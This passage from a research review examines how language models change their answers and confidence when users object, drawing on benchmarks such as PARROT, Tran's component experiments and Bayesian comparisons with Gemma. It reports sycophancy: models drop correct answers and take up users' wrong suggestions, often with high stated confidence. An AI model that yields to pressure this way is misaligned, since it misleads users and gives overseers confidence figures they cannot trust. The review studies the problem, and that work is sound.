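Turns 1 and 2 cover all the questions, but turn 3 covers only those on which the model kept its answer at turn 2. If 400 of 1,000 conversations ended at turn 2, for example, the 600 that reached turn 3 would involve the answers the model was least likely to change, which are probably right more often than the rest. A steady error from turn 3 to turn 5 is therefore weak evidence that a protocol withstands repeated pressure, and the comparison of turn 1 with turn 2 is the fairest one in the paper. Because a conversation ends when the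 model switches answers, there are also no data on what happens afterward. A model that has moved from Canberra to Sydney might move back at the next objection, or its confidence in Sydney might rise.

The rule may also affect what MTCal learns. In an example from the paper, the model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the probe assigns this answer a confidence of 0.65. The model repeats the answer after each of two objections, and the probe's confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75. After a third objection, the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, and the probe's confidence drops to 0.44. A probe could produce this pattern by learning to raise its confidence when the model repeats an answer and lower it when the answer changes.

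Marking down every changed answer would be a sound rule in these conversations, where the user never has evidence, but a poor one where the user does. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, evidence led Llama 3.1 8B to correct most of its wrong answers, and a probe that followed this rule would mark down those corrections too. Zhang and colleagues did not test their probe on conversations in which the user has evidence.

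### Larger and newer models

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are much smaller than those behind popular chatbots and may be easier to persuade. Two benchmarks cover larger models, but neither repeats Zhang and colleagues' measurements on them.

*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. It put each question to each model in two versions, one neutral and one with an added claim by a supposed expert that a particular wrong option was correct, such as "As an experienced physician with years of clinical practice, I am confident". The pressure therefore comes with the question, before the model has answered.

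To obtain a confidence for each option, they took the log-probability $m_L$ of its letter at the point where the model writes its final answer, and computed

$$p(L)=\frac{e^{m_L/\tau}}{\sum_{L'}e^{m_{L'}/\tau}}$$

Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. The follow rate in the table is the share of questions on which the model chose the expert's wrong option.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral → with claim | Follow rate | Change in confidence, right option | Change in confidence, claimed option | τ |
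|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.0% → 3.5% | 94.0% | −0.33 | +0.65 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% → 18.4% | 80.3% | −0.51 | +0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.2% → 25.4% | 69.4% | −0.36 | +0.55 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% → 70.5% | 16.1% | −0.05 | +0.06 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% → 83.3% | 10.8% | not available | not available | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% → 76.0% | 10.2% | −0.01 | +0.02 | 2.5 |
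| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 91.1% → 87.7% | 7.6% | −0.03 | +0.04 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% → 92.5% | 3.6% | about 0 | about 0 | 5.0 |

Qwen2.5 7B, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, is among the most easily persuaded models. Size matters within a family, since the follow rate fell to 36% for Qwen2.5 14B, but it doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 did worse than the 7B model. GPT-4's confidence was also higher in the wrong answers it adopted (94.8%) than it had been in its right ones (86.9%).

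The newer models gave in even less often than their low follow rates suggest, because those rates include questions on which a model had already chosen the same wrong option without any pressure. Such questions make up 83 of GPT-4.1's 133 cases and 35 of GPT-5's 47.

The confidence changes are harder to compare, because the researchers used different temperatures for different models. Suppose a model's log-probabilities for two options differ by 4, and an expert's claim reverses that difference. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence in the option it first favoured falls from 98% to 2%. At a temperature of 5, it falls from 69% to 31%. Some of Grok's apparent steadiness may therefore come from its temperature of 5. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 had similar temperatures, so the large difference between them is more trustworthy. There is little evidence for GPT-5, because the main results contain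 no confidence figures for it and near-zero changes appear only in supplementary tables.

*PARROT* also reports ECE, but its figures don't measure calibration in the usual sense. GPT-4's ECE under pressure was 0.044 on the 698 questions where it abandoned a right answer for the expert's wrong one. All of those answers were wrong, so an ECE that low would require a confidence of about 4%, but GPT-4's confidence in such answers was above 90%. The calculation appears to score the model's confidence against its own choice instead of the correct answer.

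In a later version of the paper, Çelebi and colleagues gave three models 100 very hard science questions from the GPQA set, without answer options. GPT-5's follow rate was 14%, GPT-4.1's was 27% and GPT-4's was 63%. GPT-5's accuracy still rose slightly under pressure, from 58% to 61%. The comparison does not cover confidence.

The other benchmark applies pressure after the model has answered. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. From each first answer, they continued the conversation in three separate branches, replying "Are you sure?" in one, replying "You are wrong!" in another, and asking for a confidence from 1 to 100 in the third.

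| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 | 13,795 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 | 8,543 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 | 7,876 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 | −1,785 |

Large, recent models can still abandon many right answers under pressure. GPT-5.2 dropped 72 right answers after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 93 of its 131 after "You are wrong!" In *PARROT*, Claude lost only about 7% of its right answers. The tests differ in both their questions and the kind of pressure, so a low follow rate on one test is a poor guide to how a model will behave on another.

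The confidence score adds $x$ points for a right answer given at confidence $x$ and subtracts $x$ points for a wrong one. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ therefore scores $(2p-1)x$ points on average, so whenever $p$ is above one half, it maximizes its average score by reporting 100. With the Brier score, a model does best on average by reporting $p$ itself. Gemini's 13,795 is almost exactly what it would have scored by reporting 100 every time (169 right and 31 wrong make 13,800), so Saadat and Nemzer's description of it as well calibrated does not follow from the score.

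Even if GPT-5.2 had given all its right answers a confidence of 100, its wrong answers must have averaged about 71 to produce its total, and any lower figure for the right answers would make the difference larger. The equivalent figure for Claude is about 76. Both models' stated confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet both models still abandoned many right answers when a user objected.

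Saadat and Nemzer collected confidence only in a separate branch, where the model had seen no challenge, so their benchmark can't show whether confidence changes after one. *PARROT* measures that change but not calibration. Neither benchmark measures how much pressure damages calibration in large models, so the objection about model size stands for now.

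## Which part of a user's message moves answers and confidence

The experiments so far mix several kinds of pressure. Most of Zhang and colleagues' messages only expressed doubt, while the supposed experts in *PARROT* named a specific wrong option. A message like "That's wrong, it's Sydney" both contradicts the model and supplies an answer. Shielding a model from part of a message requires knowing which part makes its answers or confidence less accurate.

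*Not One Belief*, a single-author preprint by Duc-Vinh Tran, compares the effects of different parts of a user's message. Tran asked open models short factual questions, then continued each conversation in several versions that differed only in the user's second message. In some versions, the user asks again, agrees with the model or contradicts it. In others, the message also supplies an answer, either the correct one or a plausible wrong one. The main experiments cover eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, usually on 200 questions per question set. The models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers did not vary randomly.

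The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where its first answer was right on 119 questions and wrong on 81.

| User's second message | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Contradicts, supplies no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Supplies the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Contradicts and supplies the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
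| Supplies a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Contradicts and supplies a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Asking again and agreeing repaired almost no errors. The correct answer repaired 57 of the 81 without any contradiction, and adding a contradiction raised that only to 65. (Most of the right answers that seem to turn wrong after the user supplies the correct one are artefacts of the automatic answer check.)

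Qwen changed its answers almost as often after wrong suggestions as after correct ones. It switched to the correct answer on 70% of the questions it had got wrong when the user suggested that answer, and it abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one.

Tran concludes that the supplied answer moves the model's answer and the user's stance does not. This describes repairs fairly but understates the damage a contradiction can do. Qwen lost 71 right answers after the empty contradiction, nearly as many as after the bare wrong answer. The contradiction didn't suggest an answer, so some wrong answers also became right, but far fewer. Oddly, Qwen lost only 30 when the message combined a contradiction with a wrong answer. Tran drew that message's wording from five templates, and the wording may explain the difference. Either way, the combined effect of the two parts isn't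 the sum of their separate effects.

The pattern for repairs holds across models. These are the counts out of 200 TriviaQA questions:

| Model | Wrong → right, asked again | Wrong → right, contradicted with the correct answer | Right → wrong, contradicted with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 | 84 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 65 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5 | 71 | 46 |
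| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 49 | 23 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 50 | 8 |

Phi-4 was much better than the others at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. It adopted 50 correct answers and abandoned only 8, so a model can follow suggestions without following them blindly. Mistral's count of 49 is too high because the automatic check included replies that named the correct answer only to reject it. After a model read the full replies, the count fell to 39.

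Naming the correct answer in the user's message led to many more corrections, while the wording mattered little. Tran tried 27 everyday paraphrases, and on average 27.5% of answers went from wrong to right when the message named the correct answer, compared with 2.6% when it named no answer. A hesitant "I think it's" followed by the answer worked about as well as a firm statement.

### Evidence from other experiments

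Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, reached a similar result while checking an existing benchmark, SycEval. SycEval compares objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it, and attributes the difference to timing. But in the two milder versions of the objection, only the early one names an answer. The researchers added a late objection that also names one. Across five tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14 to 49 percentage points. Adding an answer made little difference in the stronger versions, which already contained one.

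When both objections named an answer, models in three of the five tests gave in less to an objection that came before their own answer than to one that came after it, the opposite of SycEval's result. The follow rate includes questions where the user named the correct answer, so it measures how readily models adopt a suggestion, not how many correct answers they lose.

A suggestion may influence a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a repeated wrong answer with no speaker attached moved the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for a wrong answer from one named speaker. When models abandoned a right answer, they gave the new wrong one an average probability of 0.92. A high token probability after a model changes its answer therefore doesn't show that the change was justified.

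In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven large commercial models whether an action was wrong or acceptable in each of 240 short moral scenarios. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection. They then subtracted the rate of changed verdicts without the objection from the rate with it, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

Some of the objections state the opposite verdict (opinions), while others only dispute the model's verdict (disputes). Models that yield to one opinion tend to yield to others (an average rank correlation of 0.82), and the same is true of polite disputes (0.88). The correlation between yielding to opinions and yielding to disputes is −0.01. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 points, while a hesitant dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases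 were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

So hiding the user's opinion would help GPT-5 mini far more than Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment is only partly comparable with Tran's, because when there are only two possible verdicts, a user who disputes one implies the other. Huang and Zhang also caution that their comparison doesn't separate naming a verdict from expressing confidence in it. Their clearer result is that insults moved the models less than polite disputes did.

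### Four signals on the same conversation

On Qwen2.5 7B, four measures of confidence don't all move in the same direction after the user's second message, which suggests that they aren't just more or less accurate measures of a single quantity. Tran measured stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe on the same conversations. The probe was trained to recognise correct first answers and then left unchanged. The table gives the average change in each measure.

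| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Contradicts, supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Contradicts, supplies the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

Stated confidence falls after every message, even when the user agrees or makes a correction that raises accuracy from 59.5% to 84.5%. Sequence likelihood often rises on the same turns, because the model's earlier answer is now part of its input.

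Qwen's P(True) barely moves when the user asks again or agrees. When the user supplies a wrong answer, it drops by an average of 0.85 on questions where Qwen switches from right to wrong, and by 0.17 where Qwen was already wrong. Qwen adopts the user's wrong answer but gives it a low probability when asked whether it is true. After a correct suggestion, the average change is near zero, but P(True) rises by 0.15 where the answer becomes right and falls by 0.41 where it becomes wrong.

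The probe's output appears to follow whichever answer the model settles on. It rises by 0.38 on wrong answers that stay wrong after the user asks again, and by 0.64 on answers that become right after a correction. A probe trained on first answers can therefore stop tracking correctness once the user has replied, which supports Zhang and colleagues' choice to train theirs turn by turn.

Tran also computed calibration and discrimination on 195 questions for the message that combines a contradiction with a wrong answer. The probe's figures come from questions that were not in its training data.

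| Signal | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |
| Probe | 0.118 → 0.260 | 0.848 → 0.649 |

Pressure widened the gap between Qwen's average stated confidence and its accuracy from 31 to 34 points, although the ECE of stated confidence alone would suggest that calibration had improved. Qwen was unusual in being underconfident before the pressure, when it stated 28% on average and was right 59% of the time. Afterward, it stated 10% on average and was right 44% of the time.

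ECE fell anyway because stated confidence was now close to zero, and when confidence is too low, getting more answers wrong can bring accuracy closer to it. With 0% confidence on every answer, the drop in accuracy alone would have cut ECE from 0.59 to 0.44 here. The rise in AUROC is a real improvement in ranking, but from a level barely better than chance.

P(True) held up best, with the highest AUROC after the pressure and almost no change in ECE. This evidence is promising but limited, since it comes from one kind of message on one model and one question set. Zhang and colleagues used different messages and prompts on the same model and question set, and found that the errors of both P(True) and stated confidence rose. Only sequence likelihood got worse in both experiments.

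Much of this pattern is also specific to Qwen2.5 7B. Its stated confidence fell after all four messages on all six question sets, but no other model family showed the same consistent fall, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four. In Tran's check of four other models, P(True) again changed by at most 0.03 after the user repeated the request, and likelihood rose on all but Mistral. The probe's rise on persistent errors recurred on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, but not reliably for Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral or Phi-4.

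Tran had also registered two predictions before running the experiments. The first was that persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's estimate, but stated confidence fell. The second was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than stated confidence would, and the result was inconclusive. The findings about signals came from looking at the data afterwards. The disagreement between signals carries over between models, so a calibration result for one signal is poor evidence about another.

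### Errors that a fresh context leaves in place

In Tran's tests, none of Qwen's 81 wrong answers on TriviaQA became right when the user asked again. Continuing to ask through turn 5 corrected two, and asking only the original question in a new chat corrected none. When the user offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

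The design almost guaranteed that the new chat would fail. A model that always chooses the most likely token should give the same answer when it sees the same question again, apart from small numerical differences. The model also made these errors before any pressure, so there was no pressure to remove, and a new chat can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The same reasoning suggests that a new chat would bring back most of the right answers that Qwen abandoned under pressure.

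Larger follow-up tests, whose methods Tran fixed in advance, gave similar results. In four sets of 61 to 230 persistent errors from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, starting a new chat corrected at most 5%. The most effective message that didn't contain an answer only invited the model to reply, and it corrected about 12% of the errors in later samples from Llama and Qwen2.5 32B.

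Evidence helped mainly when it contained the answer. Tran inserted a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67–76% of their errors when the sentence contained the correct answer, and 2–12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions that the models had been getting right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A protocol that lets evidence through while blocking pressure therefore has to check that the evidence is relevant to the answer.

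Most messages in Tran's conversations asked for a brief answer, and none of the repair attempts asked the model to reason, so it had little room to reconsider. *Room to Reconsider* shows that allowing longer replies can make a large difference. After the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when replies were limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose less, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

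Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its first accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3 4B with long replies, the threshold is 76%. Its first accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. In Tran's experiment, the empty contradiction gives $c = 12/81$ and $k = 71/119$, for a threshold of 20%. Qwen2.5 7B was right 59.5% of the time, so the challenge did a lot of harm.

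The kind of question may explain part of the contrast. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is in the model's input when the user objects, and reasoning can lead the model to it, but with an open question about an obscure fact, the model may have nothing to reason from.

### How confident models are in a supplied answer

A model that can't tell good suggestions from bad ones when it answers might still tell them apart when asked for its confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this without user pressure in *Asking Is Not Enough*, the first version of *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They used a prompt that asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct. The model ordinarily writes both, but in the test the researchers filled in the guess and the model wrote only the probability.

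The plausible wrong answers were errors that other models had made on the same question. When no such error was available, the researchers used an answer to a different question. The first version of the paper covers three models and the later version covers five, on the same four question sets.

| Answer the model rated | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, right | 0.908 | 0.913 |
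| Its own, wrong | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Supplied, correct | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| Supplied, plausible but wrong | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| Supplied, from a different question | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| Correct minus plausible wrong, same question | 0.021 | 0.056 |

The models rejected answers that didn't fit the question, but gave a plausible wrong answer almost as much confidence as a correct one. The last row is the best comparison because it holds the question fixed. Even this small gap depends on wording. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and when the researchers supplied the first alternative form instead of the standard one, confidence was 0.019 higher for the wrong answers than for the correct ones.

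On questions the models had got wrong, they were about as confident in their own wrong answer as in the correct one (a difference of 0.008 in favour of their own). This is a problem for any protocol that settles a disagreement by asking the model how sure it is of each answer. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a check on Qwen2.5 14B showed a similar pattern, with confidence of 0.799 in correct answers and 0.705 in plausible wrong ones. Correcting this inflated confidence requires a further comparison, for example with the model's ratings of alternative answers.

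Kim and Kang recommend that papers comparing stated confidence with token probabilities report four things:

- **Source of the answer.** Did the model write the answer it is rating, or did the prompt supply it?
- **Scored answer.** Which text receives the token-probability score? When the researchers scored the reference answer instead of the model's own, the better-calibrated signal changed in 9 of 12 tests.
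- **Reading of the probabilities.** Does the score average over the whole answer or use only its first token?
- **Context.** What text comes before the answer when the researcher reads its probability?

In the later version of their paper, Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen confidence methods from twelve published studies. Only twelve of the fifteen descriptions stated which answer received the score, and only eleven stated the context. For conversations under pressure, Tran's results suggest that descriptions should also state whether the user's message contains an answer.

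### What a protocol should withhold

The user's suggested answer is the most important thing to keep out of the input when measuring a model's confidence. It gives the model a specific alternative to switch to, and models adopt it even when the user sounds unsure. Once it is in the conversation, the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. Insults had only a small effect on the commercial models, which suggests that softening the user's tone does much less.

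The user's contradiction has to be deleted along with the suggested answer, at least for models that change their answers when a user disagrees without suggesting another. Deleting only the answer would turn "That's wrong, it's Sydney" into "That's wrong", and Qwen2.5 7B lost 71 of its 119 right answers after messages of that kind.

Users are sometimes right, though, so the answer they supply is still worth keeping outside the model's input and checking against an independent source.

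## Recording confidence before the user disagrees

An operator (whoever runs the chatbot) can keep a user's opinion from influencing a confidence figure by recording the figure before the user gives that opinion. In the Australian example, the operator would store "Canberra, 80%" as soon as the model answers, so the user's later reply, "it's Sydney", could not change the stored figure. The protocol has three variants, which differ in what the model sees after the operator records the figure.

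| Variant | What the model can see when the user objects | What the operator ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded first, kept outside the conversation | Its answer, but no confidence figure | One figure, from before the objection |
| Recorded first, left visible | Its answer and its confidence figure | One figure, from before the objection |
| Asked again after every message | Its answer, plus earlier figures if the operator leaves them in | A series of figures |

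The operator can read token probabilities without adding text to the conversation. Asking the model to state its confidence requires a question and a reply. The operator has to put these in a separate branch or delete them afterwards, as Sharma and colleagues did, to keep them out of the conversation.

An operator can also ask for the model's confidence repeatedly while keeping the figures out of view. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 policy debates and privately rate their chance of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so if the two sides' ratings add up to more than 100%, they show overconfidence even though the debate has no correct answer.

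### Hiding or showing the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, recorded confidence first and then varied what the model could see. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva and their co-authors later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with the same two main findings. The 2025 preprint describes an experiment with two turns:

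1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b".
2. A second prompt repeats the exchange. It either shows the model's answer or has "xx" in its place.
3. The same prompt reports the answer of "another LLM" and that LLM's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10. The advice agrees with the model's first answer, opposes it, or is also "xx".
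4. The model gives a final answer, and the researchers read its confidence again.

Two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels make 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered each of 2,000 questions once in every condition. The researchers tracked its confidence in its *first* answer, even when it switched answers. This avoids the problem in the Canberra example, where 80% and 90% refer to different cities. To calibrate the probabilities, they chose a temperature of 3.3 using 40,000 separate questions, which gave an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88.

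Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in an average of 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice alone, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was hidden (shown as "xx"), Gemma never changed its answer if the first answer was visible, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time if the first answer was hidden too. That 12% reflects random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

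Across all conditions, showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, although the display added no information about the city. Tran found a similar rise in Qwen2.5 7B's sequence likelihood when the user merely asked again.

The other LLM was fictional, which limits what the experiment can show about calibration. Opposing advice contradicted Gemma's first answer even when that answer was right. Gemma was right about 75% of the time, so the opposing advice was correct on only about a quarter of the questions, even when the prompt gave the other LLM's accuracy as 90%. The researchers therefore compare Gemma's final confidence with the confidence that the stated accuracy would justify, rather than with the correct answers.

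The rates still limit final accuracy. If Gemma started with 75% of questions right and then changed its answer on 85% of questions, it could have ended with at most about 40% right, even if it had corrected every error.

### A Bayesian update, worked through

To judge whether Gemma moved too far, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives its first answer a confidence of 0.8, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. If the first answer is right, the adviser has made an error, which happens 30% of the time. If the first answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. The updated confidence in the first answer is

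$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63.$$

The ideal observer becomes less sure but keeps its answer. With two options, it switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence. Gemma switched much more readily. The table gives the initial confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

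| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the worked case, with a first confidence of 0.8 and advice of 70% accuracy, Gemma would therefore usually have switched.

The first row comes closest to user pressure. An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this information. An ideal observer would ignore the advice, but Gemma usually gave up its answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

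When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the worked case, this would turn the ideal drop of 0.17 into a drop of about 0.43, leaving a confidence of about 0.37. When the answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. Using that ratio and adding back the boost of 0.21 gives a confidence of about 0.67 in the worked case, close to the ideal 0.63. These estimates are rough because they apply averages to a single case, but they explain why confidence can look accurate when the answer is visible. The advice lowered Gemma's confidence too much, seeing its own answer raised it too much, and the two errors partly cancelled.

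Supporting advice moved confidence by only 1.1 times the ideal amount. Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that sycophancy isn't the whole explanation, since they would expect a sycophantic model to overreact to agreement too.

The benchmark makes the simplifying assumption that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, although according to the prompt both were trained on the same dataset. Two models with the same training may well share misconceptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Shared misconceptions still wouldn't justify Gemma's response to advice of 50% accuracy, where the prompt gave it no reason to prefer the adviser's answer.

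### Results on other models

Kumaran and colleagues tested four more models, most of them on 500 questions per condition and OpenAI's o1-preview on 150. GPT-4o and o1-preview got a harder version of the latitude task, which brought their accuracy close to Gemma's. The bias columns show how far, on average, the model's final confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the ideal observer's.

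| Model | Switched under opposing advice, hidden → visible | Bias, no advice, visible | Bias, opposing advice, hidden | Bias, opposing advice, visible | Overreaction to opposing advice, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 | 2.58× |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 | 3.40× |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 | 2.44× |
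| o1-preview | 81.8% → 36.2% | not available | not available | not available | not available |

All four models switched less when they could see their first answer, but under opposing advice, seeing it reduced GPT-4o's switching by only 4 percentage points. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI does not provide its token probabilities. The fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after opposition (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyse it further.

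GPT-4o's results also show a weakness of relying on a single first answer. When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, it gave a different answer 35.2% of the time. The researchers had random sampling switched on, and on questions this hard a second sample often differed from the first. An early record therefore describes only one sample, and some later changes would have happened even if the user had not objected.

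### Why a visible answer is hard to give up

Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of a visible answer, including that the model simply copies it. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and planted the wrong answer as its first reply. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was not just copying. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. That average covers all types of advice, so the visible answer may not be the only reason Gemma kept it.

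The researchers also tested whether the gap arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed no stored knowledge. The model still changed more of its answers when they were hidden (33.2%) than when they were visible (17.2%).

The gap disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different LLM. Gemma then changed that answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible. Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer seems to depend on the answer being its own.

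*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six recent open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as user input when asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence. An operator who asks for stated confidence right after the answer may therefore record a figure that is too high, even before any user has objected.

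### Asking for confidence during persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, tested the variant that asks again after every message. They expected it to help, because research on people suggests that repeatedly stating an attitude makes it harder to change.

Six models answered yes-or-no questions from three datasets: BoolQ (general knowledge), PubMedQA (medical research) and LatentHatred (whether a text contains implicit hate speech). The researchers kept 1,236 questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident. They then sent each model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. Some messages only repeated the false claim. GPT-4o wrote the others, which used an argument, a supposed authority or an emotional appeal. Its prompt allowed it to make up facts, so these messages contain false evidence and are harder to resist than a bare "I don't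 think so."

A separate check after each message repeated the question. One condition requested only the answer, and the other also requested a confidence score from 0 to 5. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct through all four messages, first without and then with the confidence request.

| Model | BoolQ | PubMedQA | LatentHatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% → 82.9% | 42.9% → 43.3% | 88.2% → 62.4% |
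| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% → 28.8% | 12.7% → 11.2% | 7.2% → 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 4.5% | 4.7% → 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% → 45.2% | 4.7% → 28.1% | 45.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% → 52.9% | 28.8% → 25.1% | 61.1% → 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.5% → 57.9% | 28.2% → 15.8% | 21.0% → 8.6% |

(For Qwen2.5 72B, the paper also gives a second, lower set of figures, which show a fall too.)

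The plain conversations above give mixed support for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that asking for confidence makes models more vulnerable. Resistance fell in ten of the 18 combinations and rose in eight. On average, it fell by just under 4 points, but without Qwen2.5 7B's collapse on hate speech the fall would be less than 1 point. Mistral became much more resistant on two of the three datasets.

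The conclusion rests more on conversations that added another persuasive device. Some devices changed the user's message, for example by making it more polite, adding statistics or attributing it to a supervisor. Others used the system prompt to give the model a trait such as low self-esteem. Averaged over these conditions, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations. GPT-4o-mini's fell by 18.7 points on average, and on BoolQ it dropped from 82.5% to 40.2% when the message was attributed to a supervisor. Apparently, a confidence request that barely lowers resistance in an ordinary conversation can lower it a lot when combined with other pressure.

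Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a confidence score may expose hidden doubts, that stated confidence may have little connection to what the model has learned, or that producing a score may make it harder for the model to keep its answer. They did not test these explanations against each other. They did keep the checks out of the conversation history. If that includes the confidence scores, the model never sees its earlier scores, so falling scores can't be what causes the harm. Asking for a score would then change the answer within a single check, even after the same persuasive conversation.

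Telling the model to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasion can offset much of the harm. On a set of questions where GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable, this instruction raised its resistance from 46.0% to 90.3% when the model was also asked for its confidence, and from 60.1% to 95.0% when it wasn't. Every message in the experiment argued for a wrong answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the instruction would also make the model reject a true correction.

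### Falling confidence as a warning

Asking repeatedly would be worth some drawbacks if the operator could use the scores to predict when an answer was about to change. Huang and colleagues report that confidence declines gradually before a change, and GPT-4o-mini's scores show this decline. When its answer changed at the fourth message, its average score had fallen from 4.34 at the start to 4.19, 4.06 and 3.90 after the first three messages. When its answer never changed, the score stayed between 4.48 and 4.56.

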